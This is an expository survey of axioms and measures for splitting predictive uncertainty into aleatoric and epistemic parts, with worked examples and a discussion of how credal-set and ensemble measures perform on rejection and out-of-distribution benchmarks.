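| Probability of spam | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
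| Exactly 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 or 0.25 | 0.610 | 0.549 | 0.061 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Mutual information violates the location axiom. The predictions 0.05 and 0.25 are as far apart as 0.4 and 0.6, but their mutual information is twice as high. Wimmer and colleagues compare a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.7 with one from 0.45 to 0.85. (They give the values as 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the correct values are 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect is much smaller than they report.)

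It also violates their axiom about the maximum. The uniform distribution often represents a learner that has seen no data, but it has only 0.28 bits of mutual information. The split attributes the other 0.72 bits to randomness.

Total entropy depends only on the average prediction, so it is 1 bit in every row of the table where that average is 0.5. A mean-preserving spread therefore never changes it. This violates the strict version of the spread axiom, which requires the spread to raise total uncertainty.

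Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information violates the spread axiom, and Toure and Stephens (2026) repeat the claim in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. The claim is wrong, because a mean-preserving spread leaves total uncertainty unchanged and lowers the average entropy, since entropy is concave, so mutual information rises. The example in the paper moves from "0.45 or 0.95" to the uniform distribution, which is not a mean-preserving spread because the mean changes from 0.7 to 0.5. Mutual information still rises, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

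### Variances and distances

Variance satisfies the location axiom. With two classes, the total uncertainty is p̄(1 − p̄), the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p), and the epistemic part is the variance of p. For "0.4 or 0.6", the total is 0.25, of which 0.24 is aleatoric and 0.01 is epistemic. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* extends this to more classes by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

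Sale and colleagues instead measure how far a second-order distribution is from having no uncertainty of a given kind. Total uncertainty is the distance to the nearest certain prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the distance to the nearest mixture of certain predictions, and epistemic uncertainty is the distance to the nearest case in which one distribution is known to be right. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves. The measures then become:

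Total = 1 − max_y p̄(y)

Aleatoric = average of 1 − max_y p(y)

Epistemic = min over q of the average of ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|

The total is the error rate of the best guess based on the average prediction. For "0.05 or 0.25", the total and the aleatoric part are both 0.15 and the epistemic part is 0.1. The parts do not add up to the total, but neither list requires them to.

The distance-based measure increases under some mean-preserving spreads but not others. Suppose the predictions 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, and half the probability on 0.8 moves to 0.7 and the other half to 0.9. The distance-based measure of epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.3, while variance rises from 0.09 to 0.095. The distance-based measure therefore satisfies only the weak version of the axiom, while variance and mutual information satisfy the strict one.

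Sale and colleagues state that their measures satisfy all nine axioms, but their measure of total uncertainty is not additive. Two independent fair coins are a counterexample, as they were for the distance-based total on credal sets. In their proof of additivity, they say only that the total depends on the mean, which doesn't imply additivity.

Many evidential networks output a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters act like counts of past observations of each class. With three classes, counts of (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give a total uncertainty of 0.67, because both average predictions are uniform. The epistemic part is 0.30 for the first and about 0.03 for the second.

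### The dispute over maximal epistemic uncertainty

All three epistemic measures in the table are higher for "0 or 1" than for the uniform distribution. Wimmer and colleagues object that "0 or 1" implies the outcome is not random, which is substantial knowledge, whereas the uniform distribution is supposed to represent complete ignorance. They conclude that mutual information measures divergence or conflict between predictions, not ignorance.

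Sale and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, take the opposite view. In their view, if every possible first-order distribution gives one outcome probability 1, all the uncertainty is epistemic, and it is greatest when these distributions are equally likely. They still treat the uniform second-order distribution as a maximum of total uncertainty, but their measure is also maximal for every other second-order distribution whose mean is uniform.

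No measure can satisfy the strict version of Wimmer and colleagues' list of axioms. Suppose we draw a probability p from the uniform distribution, then replace it with 1 with probability p and with 0 otherwise. The average stays the same, so the result, "0 or 1", is a mean-preserving spread of the uniform distribution. The strict spread axiom therefore requires "0 or 1" to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform distribution, but another axiom requires the uniform distribution to have the maximum. A measure can satisfy the weak version only if it gives both distributions the same value. For instance, we could cap the distance-based measure at 0.25, but "0.1 or 0.9" would then score no higher than the uniform distribution.

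Part of the disagreement is about how many labels the learner will see. Suppose several emails have the same unknown probability of being spam. If this probability is 0 or 1, the first label reveals which, providing 1 bit of information, and later labels add nothing. Under the uniform distribution, the first label provides only 0.28 bits, but seven labels together provide 1.03 bits, and the total keeps growing with more labels. A learner therefore gains more from the next label under the opposed predictions, but more from a large data set under the uniform distribution. Mutual information counts only the next label. This suits active learning, for which earlier researchers proposed the split, as Wimmer and colleagues note.

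Credal sets avoid this dispute, because both second-order distributions have the same convex hull, the set of all distributions. They also distinguish total ignorance about a coin's bias from knowing that the coin came from a machine that produces every bias equally often, whereas a uniform second-order distribution represents both. This doesn't make credal predictors better in practice, and Hofman and colleagues found both credal and second-order predictors among the best methods on ImageNet, a large image collection.

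### Why shift invariance can hide rare classes

Toure and Stephens argue that a measure should sometimes violate the location axiom. Their aim is to show which classes cause the epistemic uncertainty, since confusion between two harmless conditions matters less than confusion between a harmless and a dangerous one. They give each class k the contribution

C_k = Var(p_k) / (2 p̄_k)

where Var(p_k) is the variance of the networks' probabilities for the class and p̄_k is their average. The formula comes from approximating the entropy near the average prediction by a quadratic. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, so the same variance counts for more when the class is improbable. The contributions add up to approximately the mutual information, in nats.

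Suppose two networks assess an eye scan. The first gives probabilities of 0.45 for healthy, 0.54 for mild disease and 0.01 for severe disease, and the second gives 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09. The probabilities of mild and severe disease each differ by 0.08 between the networks, so each has a variance of 0.0016. But the second network's probability of severe disease is nine times the first's, while its probability of mild disease is only about 15% lower. Severe disease therefore contributes 0.016, and mild disease contributes 0.0016.

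Variance is at most p̄_k(1 − p̄_k), so it is small for rare classes even when the networks disagree strongly in relative terms. By contrast, the upper limit on C_k is (1 − p̄_k)/2, which approaches one half as the class becomes rarer. Toure and Stephens show that the sum of the contributions violates the location axiom and argue that this violation is what makes rare classes visible.

The approximation can be poor when the predictions vary widely. In the eye-scan example, the contributions add up to 0.0176 nats, while the exact mutual information is 0.0200. Toure and Stephens propose a warning sign based on the skewness of the predictions. It would not detect this error, because two equally weighted predictions have no skewness.

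On scans for diabetic eye disease, referring cases by the contribution of the critical classes reduced the risk of missing serious disease by 35% compared with referring them by mutual information. This comparison does not isolate the effect of violating the location axiom, because the per-class score also uses information about which classes are critical.

### Axioms for predicting numbers

In regression, where the outcome is a number, each network outputs a probability density. Suppose two networks predict tomorrow's temperature, one with a mean of 18 degrees and the other with a mean of 22, each with a standard deviation of 1. The averaged density has a variance of 5, which is the sum of the average variance, 1, and the variance between the means, 4.

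The entropy-based split also exists for densities, but their entropy can be negative, which violates the axiom that total and aleatoric uncertainty are never negative. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an entropy of −1.27 bits. Entropy also depends on the units, and expressing the same prediction in centimetres adds 6.64 bits. Mutual information remains non-negative and doesn't depend on the units. It also stays the same if every network's predicted temperature rises by five degrees, since temperature has no end points like the 0 and 1 of a probability.

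In 2025 Christopher Bülte and colleagues adapted the axioms of Wimmer and Sale to regression. They needed a way to compare how spread out distributions are, and they used variance. In *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026), Goring, Paoletti and colleagues object that this is circular, because ordering distributions by variance effectively guarantees that variance-based measures satisfy the axioms. The ordering also cannot compare Cauchy distributions, which have no variance even though some are clearly more concentrated than others.

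Their alternative is an ordering called levelling. One density is a levelling of another if it results from moving probability from regions of high density to regions of low density, without making the low regions denser than the high ones. Two densities are equally spread if, for every threshold, the regions where they exceed it have the same total size. The revised axioms require that levelling never lower aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and keep the invariance under location shifts.

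The matching measure is the size of the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%. Goring and colleagues prove that it satisfies their axioms for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Variance does not satisfy them, because levelling can lower it.

The charge of circularity also applies to this ordering, since both the ordering and the measure depend on the sizes of high-density regions. Goring and colleagues reply that their notion of equal spread can also be expressed using standard measures of how far a density is from uniform. But the choice still matters. Suppose one forecast spreads probability uniformly over temperatures of 10 to 11 degrees and 30 to 31 degrees, and another spreads it uniformly over 20 to 22 degrees. Both cover 2 degrees, so the region-based measure treats them as equally uncertain, but their variances are about 100 and 0.33. Someone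 deciding what to wear would consider the first forecast far more uncertain.

For classification, the region-based approach would support Wimmer and colleagues in the dispute over which distribution has maximum uncertainty. The uniform distribution is the most level one possible, while a density concentrated near 0 and 1 occupies a region of almost no size. Their two conflicting axioms become compatible if a spread is redefined as a levelling of the density. However, a finite ensemble consists of separate points, which have no size however far apart they are, so we would first have to fit a density to them.

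Goring and colleagues reject the spread axiom for total uncertainty. Their total compares the prediction with the true distribution, and an overconfident model can move closer to that distribution by becoming less certain. Because the total depends on the true distribution, it cannot be calculated from the model's output alone.

### Axioms as a choice of loss

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that researchers should derive uncertainty measures from a loss function instead of choosing them by axioms. They start from the subjective risk, which is the expected loss of reporting the true distribution p if the outcomes came from the model's prediction q. For a strictly proper loss, its average over an ensemble has three parts:

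average subjective risk = D(p̄, p) + average of D(q, p̄) + average of H(q)

Here p̄ is again the average prediction, H is the generalised entropy of the loss, and D(q, p) is the extra expected loss from reporting p when outcomes follow q. Under logarithmic loss, the last two parts are the mutual information and the average entropy. Under squared loss, they are the variance of the predictions and the average of q(1 − q).

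The first part, which Alamri and colleagues call grounding, compares the average prediction with reality. Neither list of axioms covers it. If ten networks all give the wrong class a probability of 0.99, their mutual information is zero, and so is every other measure of disagreement. Grounding would reveal the error, but calculating it requires the true distribution.

Their result about the location axiom concerns the middle part, the disagreement, which equals the average of φ(q) minus φ(p̄), where φ is a convex function that comes from the loss. The disagreement stays the same under every possible shift if and only if φ is quadratic.

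To see why, suppose two equally likely predictions lie a small distance h on either side of a. Their disagreement is approximately ½h²φ″(a). If shifting the pair never changes this value, φ″ must be constant, so φ is quadratic. Conversely, a quadratic φ gives a measure that depends only on the differences between the predictions and their average. With two classes, this measure is a multiple of the variance.

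For logarithmic loss, φ″(a) = 1/(a(1 − a)), which is 4 at 0.5 and 7.8 at 0.15. This is why the mutual information for "0.05 or 0.25" is about twice that for "0.4 or 0.6". With two classes, a quadratic φ cannot match logarithmic loss in giving an unlimited penalty when a model assigns substantial probability to an almost impossible outcome, so no single loss has both this penalty and invariance under shifts.

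Alamri and colleagues conclude that the axioms serve as "constraints on modelling choices, rather than as universal requirements". This fits the location axiom well. Whether a change in probability from 0.01 to 0.09 should count the same as a change from 0.46 to 0.54 depends on the consequences of mistakes and on the scale. For example, Alamri and colleagues move a credal set towards a corner of the triangle of three-class distributions without changing its size, but the same move nearly triples it on a log-odds scale.

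Defenders of general axioms can reply that some axioms hold for every strictly proper loss. Disagreement is always non-negative, is zero when the predictions are identical, and rises with every genuine mean-preserving spread, because φ is strictly convex. Other axioms fail for every such loss, so accepting them means rejecting the whole approach. Wimmer and colleagues' axiom about the maximum fails because disagreement is always higher for "0 or 1" than for the uniform distribution. The strict spread axiom for total uncertainty fails because the total, excluding grounding, depends only on the average prediction.

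The theorem also applies only to measures of this form. The distance-based measure of Sale and colleagues is invariant under shifts, but it does not come from a quadratic loss. Anyone who accepts the location axiom can therefore still choose between variance and distance.

The choice of loss also needs a reason. A hospital that knows how harmful each kind of mistake is can base the loss on that. A developer of a general-purpose classifier may not know how people will use it, but can choose a loss by imposing requirements such as invariance under shifts. The theorem also supports this use of axioms, since it shows exactly which losses such a requirement allows.

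Alamri and colleagues also object to calling disagreement "epistemic", because nothing in its formula refers to learning. In their experiments, more data made some overconfident networks more uncertain and brought them closer to the truth. Very small networks were more uncertain than the true distribution even with plenty of data. This extra uncertainty looked aleatoric, but it disappeared in larger networks. Alamri and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which resource would reduce the uncertainty. They report that Sale and others, who defended the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in 2026, also make it depend on what can change in a given setup. On that view, the failures of mutual information are evidence against one formalisation of the distinction, not against the distinction itself.

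## Do measures with better axiomatic support rank predictions better?

Experiments on classifiers agree that two measures obtained by subtraction, S^∗ − GH and the entropy gap S^∗ − S_∗, are poor at picking out a classifier's mistakes. But the axioms explain little of the difference in performance between measures, and the order of the measures changes from task to task. Hüllermeier and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that "practice confirms theory", meaning that measures with better axiomatic support also perform better.

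Researchers can't check an uncertainty value directly, because a test case comes with a label but not with the true probabilities of all the labels. Instead, they test whether the values are useful, most often with an accuracy-rejection curve. They sort the test cases by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain 10%, 20% and so on, and plot the classifier's accuracy on the remaining cases. Accuracy rises as more cases are set aside if the most uncertain cases are also the most likely to be misclassified, and stays flat if the order is random.

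The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, rejecting predictions in random order gives an area of about 80%, and rejecting all the mistakes first gives about 98%. The area therefore depends on the classifier as well as the measure. A curve that rises early and then dips can also have the same area as one that rises steadily.

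### The two measures that did badly

Hüllermeier and colleagues compared credal measures in this way in 2022. They trained random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, with 100 trees each on nine two-class data sets from the public UCI repository. They used 70% of each data set for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the curves over 100 repetitions. All the measures did well except S^∗ − GH, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and S^∗ − S_∗, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Only one part of each of the two standard splits of upper entropy therefore did well. All three measures in their own split of the worst-case error rate did well.

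*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* extends the comparison to 64 data sets from KEEL, another public collection. For each data set, the credal set comes from ten random forests with different settings, and the results are averages over ten random splits. The table covers the 59 data sets with at most ten classes. The number after ± is the standard deviation across data sets, and the fourth column gives the share of steps along the curve where accuracy did not fall.

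| Measure | Used for | Area (%) | Steps without a fall (%) | Seconds per test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH | epistemic | 87.1 ± 11.5 | 65.9 | 8.7 |
| Half the diameter | epistemic | 86.8 ± 12.0 | 64.6 | 0.004 |
| S^∗ − S_∗ | epistemic | 79.5 ± 17.0 | 46.7 | 9.3 |
| S_∗ | aleatoric | 89.2 ± 9.5 | 77.6 | 0.001 |
| Range of error rates | aleatoric | 89.2 ± 9.5 | 77.6 | 0.3 |
| S^∗ − GH | aleatoric | 83.8 ± 11.5 | 52.4 | 18.1 |
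| S^∗ | total | 88.4 ± 10.3 | 73.0 | 9.3 |
| Worst-case error of the best label | total | 88.6 ± 10.2 | 73.2 | 0.001 |

The same two measures come last in their groups, each by more than three of its standard errors. The other differences within each group are well below one standard error. The standard deviations are large partly because some data sets are much harder than others, regardless of which measure ranks the cases. Some data sets are also very small. The smallest has about 80 cases, with only 24 for testing, so the right-hand end of its curve depends on a handful of cases.

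For total and epistemic uncertainty, the distance-based measures are much faster than the older ones. Half the diameter of the credal set (the largest distance between two of its members) performs as well as GH in about one two-thousandth of the time. For aleatoric uncertainty, lower entropy is faster than the new measure. On the five data sets with more than ten classes, the area is 89.8% for half the diameter and 84.5% for the entropy gap. There are no results for GH on these data sets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the new measures again matched or beat the older ones in most comparisons.

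Both subtractions can rank predictions in the wrong order. In the earlier email example, the entropy gap is higher for the message whose label is settled than for the one whose label is in doubt, so a filter that ranks by the gap sets aside the wrong message first.

S^∗ − GH can score wide intervals too low. Upper entropy is 1 bit for every interval that contains one half, so for these intervals S^∗ − GH equals 1 minus the width and falls as the interval widens. A spam probability between 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.2 bits, while one between 0 and 0.1 gets 0.37. The filter would keep the first message, about which very little is known, and set aside the second, which is almost certainly not spam.

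### Do the axioms explain the difference?

With two classes, GH and the entropy gap are both bounded, continuous, monotone and zero for a single distribution. The axioms about joint outcomes do not apply to a single yes-or-no label, so the axioms cannot explain why GH did well and the gap did badly. A better explanation is that the gap depends on where the interval lies. Hüllermeier and colleagues had criticised this dependence on theoretical grounds, and their experiment supports that criticism but not the standard list of axioms.

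Lower entropy's result is evidence against the general claim, because the measure violates monotonicity and subadditivity but ties for the largest area in the table. Upper entropy satisfies more of the traditional axioms than any other credal measure. Lower entropy's lead over it is too small to count as a real advantage, but there is no sign that violating the axioms made its rankings worse.

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* draws a similar inference from different data. It compares maximum mean imprecision, the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event, with GH and the entropy gap on two UCI data sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each credal set is built from ten predictors, and their average is the prediction. Maximum mean imprecision performed almost identically to GH, and both beat the entropy gap. An upper bound on maximum mean imprecision, which takes less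 computation, did nearly as well, including with 100 classes, where computing GH is impractical. The paper suggests that maximum mean imprecision and GH may perform equally well because both satisfy all six of its axioms.

The earlier examples showed that neither measure satisfies all six axioms on the credal sets that ensembles produce. A simpler explanation is that the two measures rank the cases in nearly the same order. With two classes they are equal, and on a wine data set the paper found them highly correlated, while maximum mean imprecision and the entropy gap were not. Half the diameter is half of maximum mean imprecision, so it always gives the same order. The good results for these two measures in the 2025 and 2026 papers therefore come from repeated tests of one ranking and don't count as separate evidence for each measure.

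Rejection curves also cannot be used to test most of the axioms, because they depend only on the order of the cases. The square of GH is neither additive nor subadditive, since it is 1 for an unknown coin and 4 for a pair of unrelated unknown coins. But squaring keeps the order, so GH and its square have identical curves. Conversely, a measure that is always zero satisfies all six axioms in the 2025 paper, and its curve is flat.

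### What a rejection curve rewards

The best order for rejection follows from a short calculation by Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. Suppose three cases have error probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. We keep one case, then two, then all three, and average the three error rates. The first case we keep counts in all three rates, so its total weight is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, compared with 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 for the second and 1/3 = 0.33 for the third. Because earlier cases have more weight, the average is lowest when we keep the safest cases first. That order gives an average error of 0.14, and the reverse order gives 0.37.

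The ideal score is therefore the expected loss on each case. For a second-order predictor, the best available estimate is total uncertainty, calculated with the test's loss. If the test counts mistakes, the score is 1 minus the largest probability in the average prediction. Hofman and colleagues confirmed this on a data set of forest cover types, where total uncertainty calculated with each of three losses gave the best order when the test used the same loss.

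They therefore call it "somewhat questionable" to judge aleatoric or epistemic measures by rejection curves, although several of them had done so in earlier papers. If a predictor has learned with certainty that an outcome is a fair coin toss, its epistemic uncertainty is zero. Under a correct epistemic measure, that case is among the last to be rejected, even though any guess is wrong half the time. On a data set with many such cases, accuracy could even fall as cases with higher epistemic uncertainty are rejected. GH's area of 87.1%, compared with 89.2% for lower entropy, is therefore not evidence that GH measures epistemic uncertainty badly.

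### Different tasks favour different measures

Two other common tests are closer to what epistemic uncertainty is meant to capture. In out-of-distribution detection, a network receives familiar images mixed with images of a kind absent from its training data, and the unfamiliar ones should get higher uncertainty. The usual score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image ranks above a randomly chosen familiar one. In active learning, a good measure lets the learner reach high accuracy with few labels.

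Hofman and colleagues compared three epistemic measures for second-order distributions on both tasks. Mutual information, which comes from logarithmic loss, was best at detection. For an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, it scored 87.2%, compared with 86.8% for the measure based on the Brier score and 77.6% for the measure based on zero-one loss. The zero-one measure was best in active learning on handwritten digits and two sets of medical images.

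The zero-one measure, like its counterpart for credal sets, is zero whenever all the networks favour the same class, however confident each one is. This makes it weak at detection, where differences in confidence are useful. Hofman and colleagues argue that in active learning the same property directs the learner to examples where the networks disagree about the label. An axiom that allowed zero uncertainty only when all the predictions are identical would exclude this measure, even though it worked best in active learning.

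*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared credal sets with second-order distributions. Earlier comparisons often used different networks for the two, so it was unclear whether the networks or the representations caused the differences. Wang and colleagues built both from the same predictions. They gave each prediction equal weight to form a second-order distribution, and took the range of probabilities for each class to form a credal set. They did this with six kinds of Bayesian network or ensemble, ten times each. The table shows average scores, in per cent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

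| Measure | Representation | Rejection area | Detecting house numbers | Detecting clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | distribution | 98.07 | 76.6 | 86.4 |
| Variance | distribution | 98.15 | 76.9 | 84.7 |
| Distance-based | distribution | 98.23 | 81.7 | 87.3 |
| GH | credal set | 98.22 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Entropy gap | credal set | 97.64 | 78.0 | 87.4 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | credal set | 98.19 | 80.4 | 86.3 |

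Neither representation is consistently better. In significance tests across all the main data sets, which also included tissue scans and pictures of ships, the distance-based measure did best on rejection and GH did best on detection. The rejection areas differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues explain that the differences are small because all the measures rank predictions from the same very accurate networks and often reject mostly the same cases.

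The entropy gap ranks last on rejection, as in the other studies, but second at detecting clothing, ahead of maximum mean imprecision. Both tests use the same measures and the same credal sets for the familiar images, so the measures' axiomatic properties cannot explain the change in order.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the distance-based measure may do well partly because it satisfies more of the proposed axioms than mutual information and variance do. But variance is the worst of the six measures at detecting clothing, even though it rises with every mean-preserving spread and the distance-based measure does not. Both of these measures are unaffected by location shifts.

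Even two studies of the same measures on the same task can disagree. Hofman and colleagues found that their Brier-based measure, which is the same as the variance in the table, was slightly worse than mutual information at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with all three methods they tried. Wang and colleagues found it slightly better on average. The differences are less than one percentage point in both studies, so the choice and training of the networks could easily determine which measure does better.

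### Good measures on bad credal sets

How researchers build the credal set can matter more than which measure they choose. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* tests ten large image networks on pictures of clothing and house numbers. The likelihood each network had to reach on the training data ranged from a tenth of the best network's likelihood to all of it. The distance-based measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty all gave rising curves. Adding one useless model, which always predicts the same class with certainty, made the curves for total and epistemic uncertainty fall instead.

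If the useless model always answers "shirt", total uncertainty becomes 1 minus the lowest probability that any network gives "shirt", as with the broken network described earlier. That probability might be 0.0001 for a clear picture of a boot and 0.01 for a blurred picture that could be several things, which makes the totals 0.9999 and 0.99. The clear picture therefore counts as more uncertain, and the classifier sets it aside first.

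The total and epistemic measures still satisfy all five axioms in the paper. Those axioms govern how a measure's value depends on the credal set, not whether the set describes the image well. The older measures were less sensitive to the useless model, but it can still affect them. Its predictions have zero entropy, so lower entropy becomes zero for every image and can no longer rank the images.

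A single useless model is easy to find and remove. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) offers a more general check. It covers second-order predictors with two classes and measures epistemic uncertainty by variance. Ordinary calibration requires about 70% of cases with a predicted probability of 0.7 to be positive. Hoarau's epistemic calibration requires the average prediction to match the share of positive cases for each pattern of predictions separately. If half the networks predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the average is 0.5, so half the cases with this pattern should be positive.

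An equivalent condition is that the variance of the predictions equals their average squared distance from the true frequency. In the example, the variance is 0.16. If 70% of the cases are positive, the average squared distance is (0.6² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.20, which is 0.04 more than the variance. This difference always equals the squared error of the average prediction, here (0.7 − 0.5)². Networks that disagree too much therefore still meet the condition if their average is right.

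Hoarau also proves that, in an epistemically calibrated predictor, the spread of the predictions adds no information about the label once the average is known. The chance of a mistake then depends only on the average, so no measure of spread can improve on the average for deciding which cases to reject. If an epistemic measure improves on it, the predictor is miscalibrated. Rejection curves are therefore an even less suitable test of epistemic measures.

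In Hoarau's experiments, methods with similar accuracy differed substantially in epistemic calibration. Random forests were the worst calibrated of the methods that suit the variance-based definition, on simulated data and on CIFAR-10. On the simulated data, their calibration error rose almost tenfold as noise was added to the training labels. It fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than 50.

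The comparisons on UCI and KEEL data sets also used random forests, though Hoarau treats each tree as a separate prediction, while the KEEL experiments combine ten whole forests. Neither Hüllermeier and colleagues nor *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* reports whether the forests' disagreement was a reliable guide to their errors, so a low score could be due to the measure or to the credal sets it ranked.
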